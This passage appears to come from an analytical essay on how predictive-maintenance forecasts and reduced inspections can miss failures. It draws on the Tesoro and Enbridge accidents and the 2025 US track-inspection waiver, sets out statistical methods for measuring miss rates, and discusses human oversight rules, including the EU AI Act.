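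CSB's *Tesoro Refinery Fatal Explosion and Fire* explains that the curves are based on historical experience, which may not reflect actual operating conditions. Refineries report damage when they find it, but they seldom look for it in equipment that the chart classes as safe. Few data points will therefore contradict a curve, even if it is wrong. This is the same problem as with the 50 flagged faults, but across an industry. The agency later found that an earlier edition lacked several data points where equipment had failed below the curve, and some of the missing data became available only when equipment broke.

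The agency also criticised the refinery's safety culture for requiring "proof of danger rather than proof of effective safety implementation". Commenters on the draft asked what evidence supported that finding. Even if the finding was wrong about Tesoro, a forecast of "healthy" can easily shift the burden of proof in this way. An engineer who wants to open the exchanger has to show that it may be damaged, but can only get the evidence by opening it.

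It is less certain that an inspection would have saved the seven workers, because the cracks are microscopic and confined to small areas, and inspectors can miss them. The agency's main remedy was to build such equipment from high-chromium steel, which resists the damage. The case is stronger evidence that a company can go decades without learning its forecast is wrong than that one more inspection would have found the fault.

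### Cracks that nobody dug up

In 2005, Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, ran a crack-detection tool through Line 6B, a 30-inch oil pipeline that crosses southern Michigan. The tool travels inside the pipe and estimates the size of cracks. Engineers use the estimates to calculate which cracks could burst, and crews dig down to the worst ones. The tool found the cracks that later ruptured, but the company judged them tolerable and did not repair them, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

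The pipe burst near Marshall on 25 July 2010. According to NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release*, control-room staff did not discover the leak for more than 17 hours and twice pumped more oil into the pipe. That oil made up 81% of the 843,444 gallons released. The cleanup had cost over $767 million by the time the board finished its report.

The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) found that the company had used a smaller safety margin for cracks than for corrosion. The board recommended that Enbridge allow for the inspection tool's sizing errors when choosing where to dig. Suppose the company digs when a crack extends 40% through the wall, and the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A crack measured at 30% then has roughly a 16% chance of being deeper than 40%. With six such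 cracks, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is that deep. If a dig costs $100,000 and a spill costs $767 million, a dig is worthwhile if it has at least about a one in 7,700 chance of preventing a spill.

Digging only at the deepest readings also misleads a company about its tool's accuracy. Suppose 100 cracks are all 40% deep, and the tool reads half of them as 30% and half as 50%. Crews dig up the 50 it read as 50% and find every one shallower than reported. The company concludes that the tool errs on the safe side, while the 50 cracks it undersized stay in the ground. The published findings don't show that Enbridge reasoned this way, but the board did ask a pipeline research body to review inspection tools' tolerances and their chances of detecting and correctly identifying defects.

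A learned model that ranked the same cracks would have the same problem, because crews would still have to dig at some of the low-ranked ones to learn how often the model was wrong.

### Fewer inspections on US railroads

The US track waiver lets a railroad that measures track geometry every month halve its visual inspections, which makes it the largest current test of whether inspection erodes. Four large railroads have started using it. BMWED, the track workers' union, published most of the details from the railroads' notices to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The details for Norfolk Southern come from the Altoona Mirror.

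| Railroad | Waiver in force from (2026) | Miles of track | Visual inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | 2,198 | Cut to once a week, according to BMWED |
| BNSF, southern lines | 5 April | 23,933, including the northern lines | Cut to once a week, according to BMWED |
| BNSF, northern lines | 5 July | | Notice given |
| CSX | 1 July | 4,516 | Notice given |
| Norfolk Southern | 2 August | | Not cut around Altoona, according to the company |

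BMWED estimated that the waiver would cover nearly a third of the largest US railroads' track miles from July. This expansion was quick, but the FRA had approved it in advance, so it does not show a railroad gradually departing from its own rules.

Each railroad must report monthly, and the FRA committed to publishing the reports with its own analysis. BMWED, which opposes the waiver and so has an interest in what the reports show, has summarised the first ones, but its totals are inconsistent. Its website gives about 3,170 defects found by inspectors and 247 found by instruments for BNSF's southern lines and Union Pacific together, which is fewer than the first-month totals in its June letter. Both sets of totals cover a single month, so neither shows whether inspection has weakened.

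Comparing the same railroad before and after the cut is more useful. Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 defects in the baseline month and about 610 in the first month under the waiver, when they visited half as often. That is roughly what one would expect if they missed no more defects than before. A defect waits 1.75 days on average for the next visit if inspectors come twice a week, and 3.5 days if they come once. At 645 defects a month, the longer wait alone would push about 38 of them past the end of the month, leaving 607. The match is partly luck, since the weather and the state of the track differ from month to month, but there is no sign in the union's own figures that inspectors immediately began to miss more.

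The longer wait still matters because some defects, such as a broken joint bar, can become dangerous within days. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX's inspectors found 252 defects in April, before the railroad's waiver began. At that rate, if each defect waits 1.75 days longer, trains run over unrepaired defects for about 440 more defect-days a month.

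The same CSX data show why the railroads want to cut inspections. None of the 252 defects that inspectors found over 56,989 miles concerned geometry, while the instruments found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles. Inspectors could not confirm a third of those 60 on the ground, though some of the unconfirmed ones may have been real defects that appear only under the weight of a train.

### Limits that may not trip

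A railroad that exceeds the waiver's defect limits has to return to two inspections a week, and how easily it exceeds them depends on how it groups its lines. Union Pacific divided its 2,198 miles into ten groups of about 220 miles. The limit for severe defects is one per 1,000 miles tested, so a single severe defect puts an average group over the limit unless the railroad tests the track about five times that month. BMWED's letter reports that three Union Pacific routes exceeded this limit in the first month.

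CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions into one group. At April's mileage, it could find 26 severe defects without exceeding the limit, and it found one. For all geometry defects it could find 534, and it found 60. If one subdivision with average mileage deteriorated until the instruments found 100 defects there in a month, it would have about 15 per 100 miles, more than seven times the limit. The whole group would have only 0.6 per 100 miles, so CSX could keep inspecting the bad line once a week. It would have to deal with each defect the instruments found, so the danger is mainly from the faults they cannot find.

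A railroad that has cut its inspectors or enlarged their territories also cannot easily return to two inspections a week at short notice. Jared Cassity of the train crews' union SMART-TD told FreightWaves that the railroads' real aim was to reduce staff. No count of track inspectors before and after the waiver seems to be public, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

Some track also goes unmeasured. BMWED says that Union Pacific, like BNSF, left gaps in the first month, and that Union Pacific's totaled more than 100 miles. In the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a CSX inspector says that dispatchers always send the automated trains down the same tracks, and that two tracks in his territory never get one. The site is openly partisan and the inspector is anonymous, but the railroads' records should show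 whether he is right, since the waiver requires them to measure, every month, each main track it covers.

Congress may end the experiment early. The World Socialist Web Site reports that an amendment to the House transport bill would keep inspections at twice a week. The bill had not become law by November, when Davis (2026) urged lawmakers to begin again in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

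### What would count against the claim

The three accidents cannot show how often inspections weaken, because safety boards do not investigate companies that trusted a forecast and kept inspecting. At least one railroad's reduced schedule appears to have held steady. The Long Island Rail Road has had permission since 1974 to inspect its track once a week and run a geometry car every quarter, according to FRA (2025), the agency's decision on the new waiver. The lack of further cuts since then is evidence that one cut does not always lead to another, but it does not show how many defects the weekly inspections miss.

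BNSF has inspected some lines less often since 2021 and reports "substantial improvements" in defect rates there, according to the Federal Register (2025). If those rates cover only geometry, as the waiver's limits do, they would not reveal a growing number of loose spikes. A claim that the instruments missed nothing would be no better evidence unless inspectors had also checked track where the instruments found no defects. BMWED reports many cases in which inspectors found defects that automated equipment had missed. Those misses are known only because people still inspect the track, so a drop in their number could mean that the instruments have improved or that fewer people are looking.

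The best evidence that inspections have not weakened would come from someone other than the railroad. FRA inspectors could follow the railroads' inspectors on lines inspected once a week and on similar lines inspected twice, and count the unreported defects. If the weekly lines had no more of them, the unions' argument would be much weaker. The FRA says it may run its own geometry cars over waiver lines, which would test the instruments but not the inspectors. It may also pause a railroad's waiver if FRA inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's.

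The railroads' own records could provide other evidence. They will show whether Union Pacific went back to two inspections a week on the three routes that exceeded the limit, which would be a clear case of a railroad shortening the interval when the data worsened. Steady numbers of inspectors, and more extra visits to switches and joints, would count against the idea that inspections weaken through staff cuts. Inspectors on weekly schedules should also keep finding about as many defects a month as before, which means twice as many per mile inspected. A lasting fall in the monthly count could mean better track or more missed defects, and only an independent check could determine which.

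Derailments are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to settle the question soon. If the waiver lines would normally have ten track-caused derailments a year, chance alone could produce anything from 4 to 17, so a real increase of half could easily go unnoticed in the first year. Altoona's derailments may not help answer it either. The Altoona Mirror editorial *Railroad safety needs prioritizing* (2026) counts five there this year, the fifth on 1 December, and 20 since 2014. Three of this year's five came after the waiver took effect. But if Norfolk Southern has kept both weekly inspections in the area, as it says, fewer inspections cannot have caused them. Under the FRA's decision, a good record there also could not count in the waiver's favour.

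CSX has declined to collect the optional data that would test the industry's claims of earlier detection, fewer injuries and greater efficiency. The FRA plans to decide after the first year whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. If it relies mainly on the geometry limits, it will be allowing more time between inspections because the instruments found few of the defects they can detect, without knowing what has happened to the defects they can't detect.

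## How human checks and records can be arranged

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted its track waiver of 5 December 2025 partly to test the technology in the field and collect safety data, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). The waiver's twelve mandatory conditions show one way a regulator can let instruments take over part of an inspector's job, and what such rules can leave out.

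### What the waiver requires

A railroad gives 30 days' notice, names the lines it wants to include in the waiver and sends in the previous month's inspection records for them. It must train its inspectors and supervisors before it starts. It must keep the same lines in the waiver for a year, so it can't drop one whose figures get worse.

Instruments must measure the geometry of every main track and siding on those lines at least once a month. Crossovers between tracks are exempt. In return, the railroad may cut visual inspections from two a week to one. A trained employee reviews the measurements. Every reading outside the legal limits counts as a defect unless the data show that it is an error, such as the false jump in gauge that instruments can record at a frog. Staff must then measure each defect on the ground.

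After the reviewer validates a defect, the railroad has 24 hours to repair it, slow the trains or protect them in some other way. It must act at once on a severe defect, meaning one that would be legal only if the track were reclassified two or more speed classes lower.

Each group of lines is limited to 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. The railroad calculates both rates by the Saturday after each test. If either exceeds its limit, inspectors return to two visits a week from the following Sunday until both rates are back within the limits. By the fifth of each month, the railroad reports the miles it tested, the inspections it missed, every derailment, and every defect with its position and repair. The FRA has promised to publish these reports with its own analysis.

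Several of these rules stop railroads from easily making the instruments look better than they are. The return to two visits is automatic, so nobody has to argue that the track has become bad enough. The railroad must show that its instruments were working during each run, so that a broken sensor is not mistaken for sound track. The legal limits depend on the speed limit, so a railroad could avoid recording defects by lowering the speed limit just before a measurement run and raising it afterwards. The Federal Railroad Administration forbids this unless staff have repaired the track.

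The agency also does not accept a good record as evidence for fewer visual inspections if the railroad has not reduced them. This already matters for Union Pacific. Its *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports no track-caused derailments on the railroad's waiver routes, and more than 200 geometry defects found by instruments, five times as many as inspectors found by eye. It also reports that inspection coverage grew from over 17,000 track miles in March to over 29,000 in June. If those were visual inspections of the waiver routes, inspectors covered each mile about three times a week in June, more than the law required before the waiver. The track workers' union, BMWED, says Union Pacific has cut visits to once a week.

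Union Pacific does not say which routes or which kind of inspection the mileage covers, but its monthly reports must show how much it has reduced visual inspections. If it inspected more often than before, its clean record is no evidence that railroads can safely inspect less.

### Gaps in the waiver

The ceilings count only geometry defects, and a ceiling on other defects would be hard to add. Instruments record a wide gauge whether or not the railroad wants to find it. But loose spikes and rotten ties are mostly found through inspectors' reports, so a ceiling on those would reward a railroad whose inspectors reported fewer. It would work only if someone independent counted the defects.

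The rates can also mislead because they divide by miles tested, not miles of track. Suppose a group of 220 miles has six defects, or 2.7 per 100 miles. If the railroad tests 100 defect-free miles a second time, the month's rate falls to 6 / 320, or 1.9 per 100 miles, and the group is back under the ceiling. The ban on manipulating data might cover this, but the railroad could call it extra testing, which the FRA wants to encourage. Counting each defect once and dividing by the length of the track would remove the problem.

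The 24-hour limit starts only when the reviewer validates the data, and the waiver sets no deadline for that. Suppose instruments record a wide gauge at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the reviewer validates the data at 9 a.m. on Monday. The railroad has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 79 hours after the measurement. The *Secure Tracks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that the union supports, would require the government to write a single rule for deviations found by inspectors and by machines. A fixed deadline for the review, such as 12 hours, would be a smaller change and would still give staff time to discard errors.

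The railroads do not have to provide evidence of earlier detection, fewer injuries or greater efficiency, even though they gave these as their reasons for wanting the waiver. A railroad that volunteers evidence may also design its own measure, so the results may not be comparable. The FRA could test earlier detection without voluntary evidence, because the monthly reports give the position of every defect and the date of every run. It could check how often inspectors find a geometry defect at a place that instruments passed a few days before.

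Outsiders can do that check only if they have the full measurements, which would show whether the instruments missed a defect completely or recorded a value just inside the limit. BMWED complains that Union Pacific and BNSF sent in logs of their test runs and lists of defects, but not the underlying measurements. The waiver calls for "inspection records", which could mean the logs and lists or the measurements themselves.

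### How many failures a claim of reliability needs

A regulator deciding whether to cut inspections further needs to know how often the instruments miss a defect, and a clean record can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a monitoring system misses a share $m$ of failures. The chance that it warns of all $n$ failures in a row is

$$(1-m)^n \approx e^{-mn},$$

which falls to 5% when $mn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So if a system has warned of every one of $n$ failures, we can be 95% confident that it misses less than about $3/n$ of them. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, because a treatment that has harmed none of 30 patients may still harm one in ten.

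| To show that the system misses fewer than | Failures needed if it missed none | Failures needed if it missed one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A plant with four failures a year would need 75 years to collect records of 300. Fifty such plants could collect that many in 18 months by pooling their records, but only if the failures were all of one type and measured by the same kind of sensor. Someone also has to identify every failure independently of the forecast, or the missed ones won't be counted.

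The count of failures starts again whenever the maker changes the model. The National Academies expect that rules for recertifying safety systems after a change will have to expand to cover updates to machine-learning components. A maker that retrains its model every year may never collect 300 failures with one version. It could instead test each new version on stored data from old failures, provided it never used those data for training.

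Fewer observed failures are needed if the forecast only has to beat the check it replaces. If inspectors are known to miss 40% of a certain fault, six failures, all with timely warnings, are enough to show that the system misses fewer. This supports replacing one check with another, but not removing the last one. Some failures, such as a helicopter's planet gear breaking, are too rare to wait for even six, so the evidence has to come from parts that engineers damage on purpose.

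### Opening machines that the forecast calls healthy

Companies that inspect only flagged equipment cannot learn their miss rate, but they can estimate it by also inspecting a random sample of unflagged equipment. The sample has to be random because staff who choose the machines will pick the ones they already suspect.

Suppose mechanics find 50 faulty bearings among those a model flagged, and the model rates another 10,000 as healthy. If they open 300 of these at random and find no faults, as many as 98 of the 10,000 could be faulty, at 95% confidence, so the model might be catching only a third of all faults. Opening 580 without finding a fault would show that it catches at least half. To show that it catches about nine in ten, mechanics would have to open 3,900 without finding a fault, which would cost $7.8 million at $2,000 each.

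Random inspection can expose a bad system, but it is too expensive a way to prove that a system is excellent. Companies can reduce the expense by sampling bearings just below the alarm threshold more heavily, as long as they record each bearing's chance of being chosen and correct for it afterwards. They can also examine parts that come off machines for other reasons. In 1978, Nowlan and Heap described airlines doing this under the name "opportunity sampling". The 450 planet gears that a Norwegian workshop scrapped were one such opportunity. These parts cost little to cut open, though they are not a random sample.

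To compare lines inspected once a week with lines inspected twice a week, Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) inspectors would need to walk randomly chosen miles without seeing the railroad's reports or the instruments' data. If there were 15 unreported defects per 100 miles on lines inspected once a week and 10 on lines inspected twice, walking about 800 miles of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small share of the tens of thousands of miles the waiver already covers.

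### Planted faults

Random checks find few faults because faults are rare, but planting faults solves this problem. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. If inspectors find all 30 planted faults, they probably miss fewer than 10% of similar faults.

A railroad could test its checks by setting up faults on a closed siding, since it cannot loosen spikes under running trains. It could also insert an old geometry defect into the file that the waiver's reviewer reads, to see whether the reviewer catches it and how long the response takes. Engineers working on the helicopter G-WNSR puzzled over a rescaled graph. A practice graph with readings over the limit might have shown the operator that its staff were unsure how to read one.

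Whoever plants a fault must be able to cancel it before it stops a train, and must label it to keep it out of the model's training data. Planted faults also test only for failures that somebody thought of, so a perfect score on missing spikes doesn't show that the system would catch a weld that fails in a new way.

### Comparing two independent checks

When two different methods examine the same equipment, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. Suppose instruments find 50 geometry defects on a railway line and inspectors find 10, eight of which the instruments also found. The instruments then seem to catch about 80% of defects, so the total is about 50 / 0.8 = 62.5. The two methods found 52 between them, so about ten remain on the track.

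The waiver's reports could support this calculation, since they include the position of each defect. The calculation works only if inspectors look before they see the instruments' list. It also underestimates the total if the same defects are hard for both methods to find, as some are.

A second sensor is most useful if it responds to a different physical effect, but it can still miss the same failure. The Super Puma helicopter LN-OJF had vibration sensors and chip detectors for its gearbox, and neither gave warning of the cracked gear. Engineers have to test both sensors on the same damaged part to know whether one detects damage that the other misses. The waiver lets railroads submit data from ground-penetrating radar, cameras and measurements of tie condition, which could reveal some of the faults that geometry measurements miss, but it does not require any of them.

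### A trial before inspections are cut

The safest time to measure the failures a forecast misses is while people still do all the inspections it might replace. FAA guidance on helicopter monitoring provides for this through a "controlled introduction to service", during which operators gather evidence before relying on a new maintenance credit.

Under the track waiver, a railroad can cut visual inspections from the first day. It had to supply only one month of earlier records, and BMWED says instruments did not fully cover any of Union Pacific's ten groups of lines in that month. The FRA could also draw on the earlier test programmes, but several of the railroads in them never went below the legal minimum number of inspections.

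The agency could have learned more by picking half of the lines at random to keep two visits a week for the first year, while instruments measured all of them monthly. Any difference between the halves would come from the missing visits and not from weather, traffic or better instruments. Norfolk Southern's practice around Altoona comes close to providing such a comparison. The railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it uses automated inspection there only to supplement the two weekly visits. But the railroad chose where to keep the visits, and a line that had four derailments by the end of October does not represent the rest of the network well.

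A trial delays the savings and, if the instruments are better than the visits, a safety gain. This delay is a minor drawback for track, where a year yields thousands of defects to compare. It is a much larger drawback for equipment that fails once in a decade, for which a trial without planted faults would mostly record no failures.

### Records that show who decided

After a missed failure, investigators need to know what the system showed, when that information reached someone, and why the equipment kept running. Some of this is lost unless the operator records it at the time. A learned model may have changed since then, so investigators can rerun the forecast only if the record includes the model version, the alarm threshold in force, and the sensor data the model used.

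The waiver requires each report to identify the measuring system, give each run a unique number, and list each defect's largest measured value and the measurement on the ground. It does not require the report to record when the data arrived, when the reviewer opened them, or who the reviewer was. The two times would show how long the railroad waited before its 24 hours began, and would help a court decide when a careful railroad should have had notice.

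The reports also omit readings that a reviewer rejects as errors, since those no longer count as defects. If a rejected reading was correct, no published record would show it. The FRA can ask for such details, but a published count of rejected readings for each group of lines would let others notice a reviewer who rejects far more than other reviewers do.

A maintenance database should distinguish "opened and found sound" from "not opened", so that engineers do not retrain a model on bearings that only the model had judged healthy. It should also record the office decisions behind a dismissed alert, including who set the threshold, postponed the inspection or accepted the manufacturer's figures.

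### What the EU asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight part of the design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk AI system must be built so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the company using it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

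- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The first item is the most useful for missed failures, because a mechanic who knows that a model cannot detect a certain type of crack can look for it. The last two help less, because there is no alert to override when a model fails to warn. The stop button halts the AI system, but at Adamuz the trains needed to stop.

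Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the experiments found that instructions did not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on makers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. It also expects the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. A maker can put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but the operator decides how long a reviewer has for each alert. Under the 2026 amendments, companies are to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

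Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft and trains, which have their own safety laws, and it may not cover much other maintenance software either. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which gives examples to accompany its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), places predictive maintenance of infrastructure outside the high-risk category because it is "only one measure that is precautionary in nature" among other safeguards. The guidelines are still a draft for consultation.

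That reason no longer applies if an operator drops the other safeguards because it trusts the model. The examples are also hard to reconcile. A system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges counts as high-risk because its failure could let a collapse go undetected, although the bridge can operate without it. A failure in a model that predicts the bridge's own deterioration could have the same result.

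Makers that do have to comply have little technical guidance so far. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They were still developing the others.

### Someone with the time and power to stop

The strongest objection to any rule that requires human approval is that it only shifts blame to the signer if the signer has no time to check. Elish called a person in this position a moral crumple zone. The company can then say that a qualified person approved the decision.

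A regulator can partly judge whether a check is real by calculating how much time reviewers have for it. The waiver requires a trained person to review all the geometry data, and BNSF's waiver lines have 23,933 miles of track. At one minute a mile, a monthly review would take about 400 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. One full-time reviewer working alone would have about 24 seconds per mile. That might be enough if software marks the suspicious places, but then the reviewer is mostly checking what the software has already found. A regulator could ask for the number of reviewers as well as their qualifications.

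The reviewer also needs power to act. BMWED argued in its June letter to Congress that automated inspection shifts decisions about which defects to deal with first from the inspector on the track to managers reading reports. The Secure Tracks Act would give qualified inspectors authority to stop trains and order repairs, according to congress.wiki's *Secure Tracks Act* (2026), a summary of the House version. US airlines already have a similar rule for their most safety-critical maintenance. Their manuals must ensure that only someone in the inspection department's chain of command, or the senior manager over both inspection and maintenance, can overrule an inspector's decision.

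For forecasts, a named person on every shift could have the authority to slow or stop the equipment without asking anyone, and the equipment could slow or stop automatically if that person did not respond by a deadline. Under this arrangement, Norfolk Southern's analyst in Atlanta could have called train 32N's crew after the Salem reading, and the train would have stopped automatically if the analyst had not responded in time. The deadline has to be shorter than the warning time, which was about 25 minutes at Salem.

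People do not always use their formal authority to stop equipment. Inspectors at BNSF seemed reluctant to report defects that would slow trains, though they had the power to do so. An operator should therefore not judge the person with this authority by how few delays they cause, and should record decisions to keep running as well as decisions to stop. If a year passes without a stop, either nothing needed one or the person did not feel free to order it. Planting a fault serious enough to require a stop would help show which.
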